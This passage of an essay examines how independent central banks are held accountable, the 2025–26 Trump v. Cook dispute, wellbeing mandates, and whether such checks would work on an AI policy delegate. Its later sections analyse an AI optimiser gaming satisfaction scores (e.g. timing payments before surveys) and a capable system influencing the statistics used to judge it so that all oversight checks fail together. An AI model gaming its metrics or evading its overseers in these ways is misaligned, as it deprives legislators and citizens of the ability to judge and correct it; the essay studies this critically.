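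A broader inquiry can use that power more deliberately. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) invited evidence on whether the remit suits the present economy, whether the Bank has exceeded it, and whether the changes after Bernanke's review are working. These questions concern the design of the arrangement, which Parliament can change, unlike the latest vote.

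Of the three instruments, only the mandate directly limits what a committee may decide, and it does so mainly through its numerical target. A British committee that wanted 4 percent inflation could not openly pursue it, however well it argued. But it could take three years instead of two to return inflation to 2 percent, as long as it gave reasons. Letters, minutes and hearings make that choice visible and probably make members prepare more carefully, but they don't stop a committee that is sincerely mistaken.

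### What the public knows

Most people never read the minutes, and many don't know who runs the central bank. In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American pollster, asked people to pick the chair of the Federal Reserve from four names. Only 24 percent chose Janet Yellen, who had held the job since February, and 17 percent chose Alan Greenspan, who had left in 2006. People do little better on questions of substance, which test understanding better than a name does. *How Much Does the Public Know about the ECB's Monetary Policy?* (van der Cruijsen, Jansen and de Haan, 2015) reports a survey that gave Dutch households eleven statements about the ECB's objectives. On average, people judged fewer than five correctly.

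The public notices a central bank's results. The Bank of England surveys people on how well it sets interest rates to control inflation. In August 2023, dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied ones by 21 percentage points, the worst result since the survey began in 1999. Gallup found in April 2023 that 36 percent of American adults had confidence in Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Alan Greenspan's rating had reached 74 percent in the early 2000s. Both falls came after prices surged, at a time when the two central banks were publishing far more about their decisions than in the 1990s.

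So disclosure alone doesn't earn trust, and the public depends on legislators, journalists and outside economists to read the reasons and object to bad ones. These ratings also don't measure support for independence. Someone who thinks the Bank of England raised rates too late may still prefer that the Bank set them rather than the Chancellor, who would have had to raise them before an election.

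## Who can take the power back?

Hearings would matter little if legislators could never act on what they heard. If nobody can revoke a central bank's independence, voters have no way to influence interest rates. But if politicians can revoke it whenever they like, they can do so just before an election, and people will have no reason to believe the promise of low inflation that justified the delegation.

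### What an override should cost

One way out is to let the government overrule the central bank, but with a penalty for doing so. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a strict central banker and suffers a fixed penalty, such as public embarrassment, if it overrules the banker.

The earlier example of inflation bias shows how this works. Suppose the central banker keeps inflation at zero in all conditions, and the public expects her to continue. By overruling her, the government could reduce its loss by

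(4 − ε)²/12

where ε is again the shock to output, in percent. In a normal year the gain is 1.3 units. It is 4.1 if a shock cuts output by 3 percent, and 8.3 if a shock cuts output by 6 percent. A government that had to pay 5 units to overrule her would put up with her in normal years and ordinary recessions, but not in a disaster. People would allow for this and expect slightly more than zero inflation, though much less than the 2 percent they would expect if the government set policy itself.

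In Lohmann's model, the central banker responds to a deep slump before the government acts, loosening policy just enough that overruling her is no longer worthwhile. The power to override her can therefore influence policy for decades without anyone using it, so we can't tell from its disuse whether it works or everyone has forgotten about it.

### Four legal routes

The difficulty of overruling a central bank varies widely from place to place.

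| | How elected officials can overrule the central bank | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress passes an ordinary law | Not to take over interest rates |
| Euro area | All 27 EU countries ratify a treaty change | No |
| Britain | The Treasury issues an order in "extreme economic circumstances", and both Houses of Parliament must approve it within 28 days | No |
| Australia | The government issues an order after a formal dispute and explains it to Parliament | No |

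A British order lasts at most three months, and the Treasury must consult the governor first. A Chancellor who merely found interest rates too high would struggle to call that an extreme circumstance. But even without an emergency, a Chancellor could raise the inflation target from 2 to 3 percent in the yearly letter to the Bank of England, and Parliament could repeal the 1998 Act by a simple majority. The Bank's main protection is the embarrassment and investor reaction that either step would bring.

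Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 requires the treasurer (the finance minister) and the bank to try to agree on policy. If they can't, the bank puts its view in writing. The government may then decide the policy itself, but it must accept responsibility and give Parliament both its own reasons and the bank's.

An independent review recommended abolishing this power in 2023, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to do so. Two former treasurers from opposing parties, Paul Keating and Peter Costello, objected. The reforms that Parliament passed in 2024 kept a power to overrule the bank. While the parties were still negotiating, the Greens urged Chalmers to use it to cut interest rates, and he refused. Both sides of the debate can cite this episode, because the power attracted a demand for easier money, but a treasurer who would have had to defend the order in Parliament found it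 easy to refuse.

The ECB has the strongest protection. A government that won an election by promising to change the bank's mandate would need 26 other countries to agree, some of which might hold referendums. Even dismissing a national governor is difficult. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the head of its central bank from his duties, and the European Court of Justice annulled the decision a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. This protection makes the ECB's promise to keep prices stable very believable, but it leaves voters with almost no way to take the power back.

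### Two banks that lost their charters

The United States has twice let the charter of an independent national bank lapse. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts this history in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that kept a Federal Reserve governor in office. Congress let the First Bank of the United States's charter expire in 1811, then created a Second Bank in 1816 after financial instability followed the War of 1812. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, attacked the bank as serving the rich, and easily won re-election.

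Almost 80 years passed before Congress tried again to establish a central bank, and in that time there were panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. Roberts blames these largely on Jackson, which seems too much to attribute to one veto. Jackson acted openly and voters could judge him for it, but a democratic override can still turn out badly.

The two banks also bear on Downey's plan for regular re-chartering. Because their charters expired after twenty years, one president could end the Second Bank by vetoing its renewal. The Fed's regional banks also had twenty-year charters until Congress made them permanent in 1927. A president could now protect the Fed from a hostile Congress with a veto, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override it.

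### The campaign against Cook and Powell

Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to change the people who set them. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, a federal housing official, posted a letter alleging that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed, by claiming two homes at once as her main residence. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on her to resign. On August 25 he declared that he had fired her, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years.

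Cook denied the accusation and sued. In September a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The administration then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it.

Early in 2026 the Justice Department also sought to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over brief testimony he had given about the costly renovation of the Fed's headquarters. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, as Rugaber reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). According to WHYY's *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026), the Republican senator Thom Tillis had threatened to block Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, while the investigation continued. It is hard to tell whether the judge's ruling or Tillis's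 threat did more to end it.

The Senate confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45 on May 13, two days before Powell's term as chair ended. Only one Democrat voted for him (Roll Call, 2026). Warsh had told senators that Trump never asked him to commit to any interest-rate decision. Powell announced that he would stay on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump another seat to fill. He cited "unprecedented" pressure on the Fed's independence (Quartz, 2026).

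Trump got a chair of his choosing, Warsh, in the ordinary way, when the previous chair's term ended. That did not give him control of interest rates, at least at first. Under Warsh, the FOMC left its rate unchanged just before the midterm elections.

The Justice Department said on October 2 that it would not reopen its criminal investigation of Powell. The Fed's inspector general had just found no grounds for a criminal referral, though he criticised lax oversight of the renovation, according to Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche did not rule out looking further into the Fed's oversight of the project.

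### Two rulings on the same day

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress may not bar the president from dismissing at will the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that many other agencies relied on. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to leave Cook in office while her case continued. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

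The administration had argued that courts could not review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, and that any concern about the governor's conduct or fitness was enough. Cook replied that only misconduct in office or ineligibility for the job could count. The majority rejected both positions. A valid cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, Roberts reasoned, a president could use any misstep as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

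The majority ruled on the narrow ground that Cook had received no proper notice and no chance to respond. It did not decide whether mortgage fraud would meet this threshold or whether she had committed any. The Supreme Court required some explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so, whereas Trump's lawyers had suggested that a social media post was enough notice. Roberts added in a footnote that the president was free to try again.

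The majority also had to explain why the Constitution lets Congress protect Fed governors but not trade commissioners. Its answer was mainly historical. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Congress responded by limiting its own power and giving a separate bank the job of maintaining a sound currency. The founders then kept the First Bank free of presidential control, and their successors did the same for the Second. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed belongs to this tradition, and that any change "must come from Congress, not the courts".

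### Is the Fed really different?

In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the history, arguing that the early banks held no government power over anyone. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or rescue them in a crisis. The Fed's designers modelled it on Germany's central bank, and one of them, Paul Warburg, later called the result a "most radical change". Thomas also argued that the Constitution gives the president authority over officials who exercise executive power, no matter how well independent officials might run the economy.

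Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions in one case and an exception in the other. She thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs, especially since the administration had not challenged the Fed's protection and neither side had argued about it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the majority had settled too much at such an early stage.

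The vote was less close on the Fed's independence than it looks. Only Thomas argued that protecting its governors was unconstitutional. The other three dissenters left that question open, so they might still vote either way.

Thomas and Barrett have the better argument about the early banks, which were closer to large commercial lenders than to a modern central bank. The commitment problem would have been a stronger reason for the exception, but a harder one to limit, as Tucker warned about delegation in general. A court that relied on that reason alone would have had to explain why trade commissioners did not qualify.

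The majority kept the exception small by relying on history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, though courts might find others with precedents from the founding era. The majority also said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

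This limits how far Americans can copy the arrangement. If Congress created an agency to adjust benefits or taxes, with or without an AI system to do the calculations, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Giving the job to the Fed might not solve the problem either. Britain has no such constitutional rule, and its Parliament could protect a new delegate with an ordinary law, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

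### The second attempt

Trump acted on the footnote on October 9, 2026, when he set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine the accusation against Cook and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Roberts had mentioned in his opinion that President William Howard Taft convened a committee of inquiry before dismissing two customs officials.

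The panel that will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook has three members: Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the agency that enforces employment discrimination law; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. Cook's lawyers called the panel biased, and the White House moved the hearing to December 14. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), her lawyer described the panel as a façade for a decision already made. Cook refused to take part, although the panel had warned that it might hold her absence against her.

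If Trump dismisses her again, judges will have to decide what they left open in June. A hearing before the president's own advisers may satisfy the requirement of notice and a chance to respond, since the majority said that written arguments could be enough. But such a hearing would not show that the alleged fraud made her unfit for the job. Congress could settle some of this by listing the valid causes for dismissal or specifying who conducts the hearing, but so far it has not changed the law.

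### Partial reversals in Latin America

Governments that resent their central banks rarely repeal outright the laws that make them independent. Many Latin American countries strengthened central bank independence in the 1990s. In *Central Bank Independence in Latin America* (2023), Cristina Bodea and Ana Carolina Garriga found that when governments there later took powers back, the reversals were small and partial.

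A central bank can lose much of its independence in practice even when the law changes little. In January 2010 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, tried to dismiss the central bank's governor, Martín Redrado, who had resisted using the bank's reserves to pay government debt. A judge reinstated him the next day, but he left office within weeks. In 2012 Argentina's Congress gave the bank additional goals, including employment, and let it lend the government more. The amended law still barred the president from giving the bank orders. By most private estimates, inflation stayed above 20 percent a year.

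Part of the explanation may be that repeal is conspicuous and needs votes in the legislature, while a government can appoint a friendlier governor once the post is vacant. Legal scores would then miss much of the lost independence, as they did in the countries where Bolhuis and colleagues found frequent political appointments.

### Politics behind the law

Redrado and Cook both won in court at first, but Redrado had too little political support to keep his job. In Washington, judges enforced the statute and a senator from Trump's own party held up a nomination. Without their resistance to the president, the words "for cause" would have protected very little. A legislature that wants an independent delegate therefore needs enough politicians and voters who will defend the delegate when it makes an unpopular decision.

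A government that delegates power also needs a better way to express disagreement than dismissing officials. If Trump removes Cook, the official reason will be her mortgage, and he won't have to say what interest rate he wanted or why he thought the committee was wrong. Her replacement could vote until 2038, whereas a British government order overriding the Bank of England would expire after three months.

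Unlike the ECB's critics, an Australian treasurer can overrule the central bank, but would have to state the policy openly and publish the bank's objections next to it. If inflation then rose, voters would know whom to blame. This makes the power politically risky to use for short-term gain, but a government willing to defend its case can still use it.

Ministers can lose the ability to use even a sensible override. A treasurer has to know what interest rate to order instead, and Downey's worry about legislatures applies to ministers as well. Chancellors could get some practice from Britain's open letters if they used their replies to say what the Treasury would have done differently.

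## Can wellbeing serve as a mandate in the way inflation does?

A treasurer can sensibly overrule a central bank only because everyone knows what the bank is supposed to achieve, such as 2 percent inflation. An AI that optimises wellbeing would need an equally clear goal, and some economists who study happiness think they have one.

### The case for life satisfaction

In *A Happy Choice* (2019), Frijters, Clark and colleagues argue that governments should aim to make people more satisfied with their lives. They note that Western thinkers have accepted some version of this goal for about 300 years. But from around 1930 to 1990 most economists thought happiness impossible to measure, so governments relied on substitutes such as national income. British surveys now ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), so nobody else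 has to decide how much a job matters to them compared with a marriage.

A single measure would also help governments compare unlike things. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) points out that a government with several objectives still needs a way to decide how much each one matters.

The survey answers seem to contain real information. About 99 percent of people answer the question, a higher rate than for questions about income. Friends and interviewers who rate a person's happiness tend to agree with that person's own answer. Dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit, and unhappy couples are more likely to separate. In one experiment, people chose between hypothetical lives, such as one with more sleep and one with more money. In 16 of the 17 choices, at least three-quarters picked the life they said would make them happier. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, an Oxford economist quoted in the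 Financial Times' *Discord over use of happiness metrics to steer policy* (2024), finds three decades of such evidence "pretty convincing". This evidence supports the claim that the answers mean something more strongly than the claim that one person's 7 equals another's.

A government that took life satisfaction seriously as a measure would spend differently. Frijters and colleagues report that in Britain, losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points and recovering from depression raises it by 0.71, while doubling a household's income raises it by only 0.14. They propose ranking all possible policies by the extra happiness each produces per pound, then funding them from the top until the money runs out. Elected politicians would still set the total budget.

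They admit that the measure is volatile, and that people's answers can be dishonest or depend on the survey's design. But they point to the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health officials use to compare treatments. It began as a rough measure, and decades of criticism improved it while officials were using it.

### What governments do with it

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It extends the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) beyond health to the rest of life. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a training scheme raises each participant's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, each gains 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the £10,000 figure comes from the official value of a QALY, and the £16,000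 figure comes from estimates of how much extra income raises satisfaction.

The Treasury kept the WELLBY when it revised its main manual on public spending, *The Green Book* (2026). But it tells officials that no single figure is enough to show whether a project is good value, and that they shouldn't use such figures to compare projects with different objectives. That rules out the general ranking Frijters and colleagues want, and leaves ministers free to consider the WELLBYs and still choose something else.

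New Zealand went further for a time. Its Treasury created a framework for measuring living standards in 2011, and in 2019 the government presented a "wellbeing budget" that set aside about NZ$26 billion over four years, according to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*. The *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* then required governments to explain how wellbeing objectives had guided their budgets. Parliament repealed these requirements in the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, with effect from July. Even before the repeal, the framework tracked many indicators and left ministers to weigh them.

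### Can a legislature specify the goal?

Tucker would delegate to an independent agency only if the legislature can specify its goal. Life satisfaction meets this condition better than a vague phrase such as "safety and soundness", because it is a number. But the delegate would have to make that number as high as possible, whereas a central bank has to hit a particular one. Anyone can see that a bank has missed its target if inflation is 5 percent, but if average life satisfaction is 7.5, nobody can tell whether the delegate has failed, because nobody knows how high it could have been. The legislature could set a target of 7.8, but a recession or a pandemic might move the average more than any policy would.

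Legislators would also have to decide whose satisfaction counts, and how. Frijters and colleagues give the example of a policy that trebles the number of births but halves the WELLBYs each person enjoys. Total WELLBYs rise by half, so a delegate told to maximise the total would choose the policy, while one told to maximise the average would not. Young children and people with severe dementia can't answer the survey, so someone must answer for them.

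The delegate also has to know how much a year of life is worth when a policy saves lives. Suppose a treatment gives a year of life to someone whose satisfaction is 5. If living has no value at a satisfaction of 0, the treatment produces 5 WELLBYs, worth £65,000. One study of British respondents put that point at about 2, which would reduce the benefit to 3 WELLBYs, or £39,000. The choice of zero point would affect how much money went to hospitals rather than, say, parks.

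### Do people agree on it?

New Zealand's experience suggests that wellbeing has less support than low inflation, even though hardly anyone wants other people to be less happy. Nicola Willis, the finance minister behind the repeal, said in the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing. She wanted the Treasury to concentrate on those instead of "hazy feel-good ideas". The campaign group WEAll Aotearoa, in its *Public Finance Act Submission*, called the change a significant step backward.

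Both sides favoured wellbeing but disagreed about what it consists of and whether the Treasury should report on it. The requirement lasted only six years, while the same governing parties had agreed to narrow their central bank's remit to price stability. A goal that a new government is likely to abandon is a poor mandate for a delegate with long-term protection from politicians.

Electoral incentives also weaken the commitment argument for that protection. According to *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy*, wellbeing is the outcome that most determines whether a government wins re-election. If so, politicians already have good reason to raise it.

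A minister facing an election might prefer a brief rise in life satisfaction to an improvement that takes ten years. Hosting the 2012 Olympics raised Londoners' life satisfaction by about 0.14 points, as much as doubling their incomes would, but the effect disappeared within a year. A delegate could resist the temptation to pursue such brief gains only if its mandate covered lasting satisfaction, which takes much longer to measure.

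### Do the tools have known effects?

Almost all economists agree that raising interest rates lowers inflation, though they argue about how much. The evidence on wellbeing is much more uneven. Frijters and colleagues propose an official list of effects, with each figure based on the best available study. In their first list, doubling a household's income adds 0.14 points in Britain, 0.3 in Sweden and 0.5 in eastern Germany.

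The Swedish figure comes from an unusually good study of 3,362 lottery winners, who won nearly $100,000 on average. Chance decided who got the money, so the winners' later satisfaction probably reflects the money itself. Few policies have evidence of this kind. HM Treasury acknowledges that only a small number of wellbeing studies use randomized trials or similar natural experiments.

Results also change with the scale of the analysis. Education is a poor predictor of an individual's life satisfaction but a strong predictor of a local area's, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Respecting the subject in subjective wellbeing public policy* (2021). A delegate might cut spending on schools if it used the individual result, or increase it if it used the local one.

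Better research could fix some of this, and an AI system might help by running many small trials at once. But What Works Wellbeing, the British research centre that Frijters and colleagues relied on, closed in April 2024. It was one of the bodies meant to collect the results.

### Two policies

Even perfect evidence would leave the question of who should benefit. Suppose a government can afford one of two policies that cost the same.

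| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Their life satisfaction now | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Gain for each person | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| WELLBYs a year | 100,000 | 75,000 |

Policy A might be better parks in prosperous suburbs, and policy B intensive help for people with serious debts. A has the larger total if all gains in wellbeing count equally. But B wins if a point gained by someone whose wellbeing score is 3 counts for over a third more than a point gained in the suburbs. At a weight of 1.5, for instance, B scores 112,500 and A scores 100,000.

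Frijters and colleagues recognise the problem and sensibly suggest asking the public how much extra weight the miserable should get, but this implies that the measure can't determine the weight itself. Whoever writes the mandate has to decide how much a society owes its unhappiest members, which is the kind of question people vote on. Giving them no extra weight is also a decision, and it favours A.

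Governments sometimes write such weights down. The Green Book has a formula for money that counts £1,000 for a group with half the typical income as about £2,460, because an extra pound is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. That reason doesn't carry over to WELLBYs, which already measure what the money does for people, so extra weight for the unhappy needs a separate argument about fairness. The Treasury also makes officials show ministers the figures with and without the weights, whereas a system that acts by itself has to use one or the other.

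The choice between A and B also depends on fragile measurements. If policy A raised satisfaction by 0.07 points instead of 0.1, B would win even on a simple sum. The sum also assumes that a rise in satisfaction from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9. HM Treasury states this assumption, but the survey can't confirm it.

### Price indices have weights too

Measures of inflation have a similar problem. A consumer price index weights each product by its share of total spending, so households that spend more count for more. Suppose one household spends £80,000 a year, a tenth of it on food, and another spends £20,000, a quarter of it on food. If food prices rise by 10 percent and nothing else changes, the richer household's costs rise by 1 percent and the poorer one's by 2.5 percent. Inflation is 1.3 percent if the households are weighted by spending and 1.75 percent if they are weighted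 equally.

Statisticians also have to decide how to treat owner-occupied housing and how to account for a new phone that works better than the old one but has the same price. None of these choices is neutral, and legislators rarely debate them.

So contestable weights don't disqualify a measure. They matter less for inflation because the committee sets one policy rate for everyone. If inflation looks half a point higher, the committee may raise that rate a little more, but it can't give money to one household instead of another. A delegate that controlled benefits and local budgets could, and the weights in its mandate would largely determine who got the money. Parliament could debate and fix those weights in advance, as it could with the aims of Blinder's tax authority. That would take one large distributive choice away from the delegate, but it would still decide which groups to help and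 which services to cut.

### A signal for frequent adjustment

Even with an agreed mandate, a delegate that adjusts policy often needs a measure that responds quickly and reliably.

| | Consumer price inflation in Britain | Life satisfaction in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main official figures | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Delay before publication | About three weeks | Usually several months |
| Source | Prices that sellers charge | People's ratings of their own lives |
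| Range from 2011 to 2023 | About 0 to 11 percent | Yearly averages of about 7.4 to 7.7 |

Infrequent measurement is the easiest problem to fix. During the pandemic, Britain's statistics office asked a smaller sample the same wellbeing questions every week, and an AI system could survey people daily. Detecting real changes is harder because average life satisfaction barely moves, so differences between small samples are mostly due to chance.

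Policy A would raise the average in a country of 50 million adults by 0.002 points. People's answers typically differ from the average by about 2 points. If the office surveyed 10,000 people before the policy and another 10,000 afterwards, the margin of error on the change would be about 0.055, or 27 times the effect. It would need to survey nearly eight million people each time to shrink the margin to 0.002.

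A delegate could learn from well-designed trials that survey the people affected, but very little from watching the national average. Surveying about 3,100 people who got the policy and 3,100 similar people who didn't would bring the margin of error down to 0.1, the size of the gain itself. Each trial would also have to run long enough to show whether the effect lasted. Frijters and colleagues cite a German study in which new wind turbines lowered nearby residents' life satisfaction by about 0.14 points, but the effect disappeared within five years. A system that reacted to the first few months of answers might remove the turbines because of a temporary effect.

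Answers can also change when people's lives haven't. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, on a similar scale, when Gallup's interviewers asked them about politics first. That is more than the estimated effect of losing a job in Britain. People also tend to give more cheerful answers to an interviewer than on an online form. Statisticians can keep the questionnaire constant, but they can't control how events such as an election campaign affect people's mood.

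People may also use the scale differently from one another. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study that asked Americans and Dutch people to rate the finances of imaginary people as well as their own. Once the researchers used those ratings to put everyone on a common standard, the difference in financial satisfaction between the two countries disappeared.

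### How optimising could corrupt the measure

These problems would get worse once money depended on the answers. If a town got more funding when its residents reported low satisfaction, they would have a reason to understate how satisfied they were. A single answer would hardly matter, but a council or campaign group could encourage thousands of people to do this. Goodhart's law, which helped explain the failure of Britain's money targets, would apply here too.

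People may also respond differently to a policy once they know its purpose. Fabian and colleagues discuss a study of call centres in which happier workers were more productive. If an employer introduced a wellbeing programme to raise productivity, workers who saw it as a trick to get more out of them could end up less happy and less productive.

The delegate could distort the wellbeing measure without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI system tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise satisfaction scores. Scores might rise when benefit payments arrive the day before the survey, or when official letters remind people how much worse off others are. Neither change would improve anyone's life much, but the system would keep both because it selects changes only by their effect on scores.

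A monetary policy committee has fewer opportunities of this kind because it has few tools and separate statisticians measure prices. Governments have more scope to manipulate inflation figures, and some have done so. Argentina's government published figures far below private estimates for years, but economists there could expose the gap by checking prices in shops. Outsiders could likewise expose falsified wellbeing results by running their own survey. But that survey wouldn't reveal that people had learned to expect less, because they would give it the same answers.

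Low expectations are already a problem for measures of life satisfaction. When Fabian and colleagues worked with people in financial hardship to define wellbeing, one participant objected to life-satisfaction questions. She said she had once thought the domestic abuse she experienced was normal, and so not something to be dissatisfied about. If a support service had helped her see it differently, her score might have fallen at first, and a system optimising for quick gains could count that service as a failure.

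An independent office could run the survey on dates the delegate didn't know, and legislators could forbid the delegate from influencing how people answer. These safeguards would stop the payments timed for the survey. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because almost everything a government does affects what people expect from life.

### Who decides what wellbeing means?

Some critics object to the whole approach, however good the data. *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), Singh and Alexandrova's reply to Frijters and colleagues, rejects three assumptions it attributes to them: that policy should depend on each factor's net effect on happiness, that experts at the centre should run it, and that only people who don't value happiness could object. Singh and Alexandrova want several measures of wellbeing, more attention to local circumstances, and public participation.

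Fabian and colleagues develop this criticism by arguing that calling a life good is a value judgement as well as a description, so an economist who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction has taken a position on what matters. They accept that experts know more than most citizens about complex technical problems, but not about citizens' own wellbeing. They call the usual approach the "social planner perspective", because an outside expert decides what would be best for everyone.

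In their alternative, the "citizen's perspective", the people affected would help define wellbeing, choose the measures and make the decisions. One such project began with a wide survey, followed by a working group, a workshop to test its conclusions and a second survey. The results can differ from what a central planner would expect. One Indigenous group in Australia included the quality of recent fishing at local water holes in its account of wellbeing, and a district full of retirees might not want the new employers that officials hope to attract.

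Fabian and Pykett (2021), in *Be Happy*, add a comparison with "nudges", small changes in how officials present choices, such as enrolling people in a pension unless they opt out. Supporters defend nudges by saying they help people reach goals they already have. Fabian and Pykett argue that this defence doesn't cover policies meant to improve people's mental states directly, since people may not have asked the government to improve their mood.

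The main reply to these critics is that measurement helps citizens hold governments to account, which Fabian and colleagues accept. They cite "scared straight" programmes, which officials widely believed would frighten young offenders out of crime, but which a randomised trial found made crime more likely. Without the trial, the officials' confidence would have been hard to challenge. Frijters and colleagues argue similarly that a public list of estimated effects forces critics to produce better estimates instead of just complaining. Participation also has weaknesses. Well-organised residents often use local consultations to block new housing, which harms people who would have lived there.

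This reply justifies publishing wellbeing figures and testing policies against them, but not letting the figures determine policy. Voters can use a measure to judge a government even if they reject it as a complete account of a good life, but a delegate told to maximise it has to treat it as complete.

Fabian and colleagues don't want participation in every policy area. They accept that it is slow and expensive, and that central experts have the advantage in areas such as national statistics and defence. If a system changed policy daily, citizens couldn't deliberate over every adjustment, but they could meet every few years to choose the measures and weights. The delegate would then work within those choices until the next review, as the Bank of England works within its remit.

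But locally chosen measures can't be added together, because good fishing in one place and shorter commutes in another have no common unit. A legislature that wanted a single number to maximise would have to overrule some of the people it had consulted. If it kept all their measures, the delegate would have to decide how to trade them off, which is the political choice the mandate was supposed to settle.

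## Would the checks on central bankers work on an AI?

A legislature that agreed on a wellbeing mandate would still have to make its delegate follow that mandate. With a central bank, legislators set a target, read the reasons for decisions, question the officials and sometimes replace them. These checks all assume that the delegate is a group of people.

### The case for an AI delegate

The best reason to hand a policy to an AI system would be that it produced better results. Under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by using their own judgement. Fishermen, for instance, all have reason to keep the fish stock from collapsing, but none of them can count the fish. If an agency's quotas would preserve the stock better than their own guesses, then on this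 view they ought to follow the quotas.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI delegate's record the most promising way to justify it, because nobody has to understand its reasoning. People need only compare its results with what would probably have happened otherwise. They already judge central banks in much the same way, since hardly anyone who accepts an interest-rate decision could reproduce the forecast behind it.

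An AI system also has no election to win, no next job to consider and no friendship with a president like the one Arthur Burns had with Nixon. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who would resist the temptation to inflate, and Walsh proposed paying one to resist it. Designers could try to train an AI system to have the right preferences, but training doesn't reliably produce the aims they intend.

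Getting better results doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a patient should stop drinking, but has no power to order it. Raz allowed for this, because he thought that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. How much a country owes its poorest pensioners is plausibly one of those matters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy isn't enough to make government agencies' decisions legitimate, because agencies are also legally expected to give reasons, let people take part and submit to review.

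### Why the checks might fail together

Raz's test works only if people can judge the delegate's record, and Rost doubts that they always could. He argues that theories of democratic government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which nobody needed to state because it had always been true.

Central banks are his example of accountability that works despite a gap in expertise. They disclose their decisions and justify them to legislators, and politicians can sanction them by replacing their leaders. With help from staff economists, legislators can tell whether inflation is on target and whether a governor's explanation makes sense. Each of these checks also works without the others. A secretive bank may still have to answer hard questions at a hearing, and a governor who evades them may still lose the job.

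Rost then imagines a delegate far more capable than any human institution at most of the work of government. Even if it published everything, nobody could follow what it published. Legislators who questioned it couldn't tell a sound answer from a persuasive one, and they could threaten to replace it only without knowing whether it had done badly. All three checks would fail because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the work for themselves.

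Suppose there are three checks, and each misses 30 percent of bad decisions. If the misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of bad decisions get past all three. If all three checks miss the same decisions, 30 percent get through, the same as with a single check.

Results would also become harder to judge. Legislators might see that people were better off but not know whether the delegate was responsible. A very capable system could also anticipate and influence the statistics people used to assess it. Eventually, only the system might be able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

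Rost generously assumes that the law limits this delegate to certain tasks, that people can override it, that its authority needs regular renewal, and that it really tries to carry out its mandate. He tests it on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from arbitrary power, confinement to its tasks, and resilience. He finds deep problems with four of the six. Better design might solve two of them, by having courts enforce the limits on its tasks and by using several systems that check one another.

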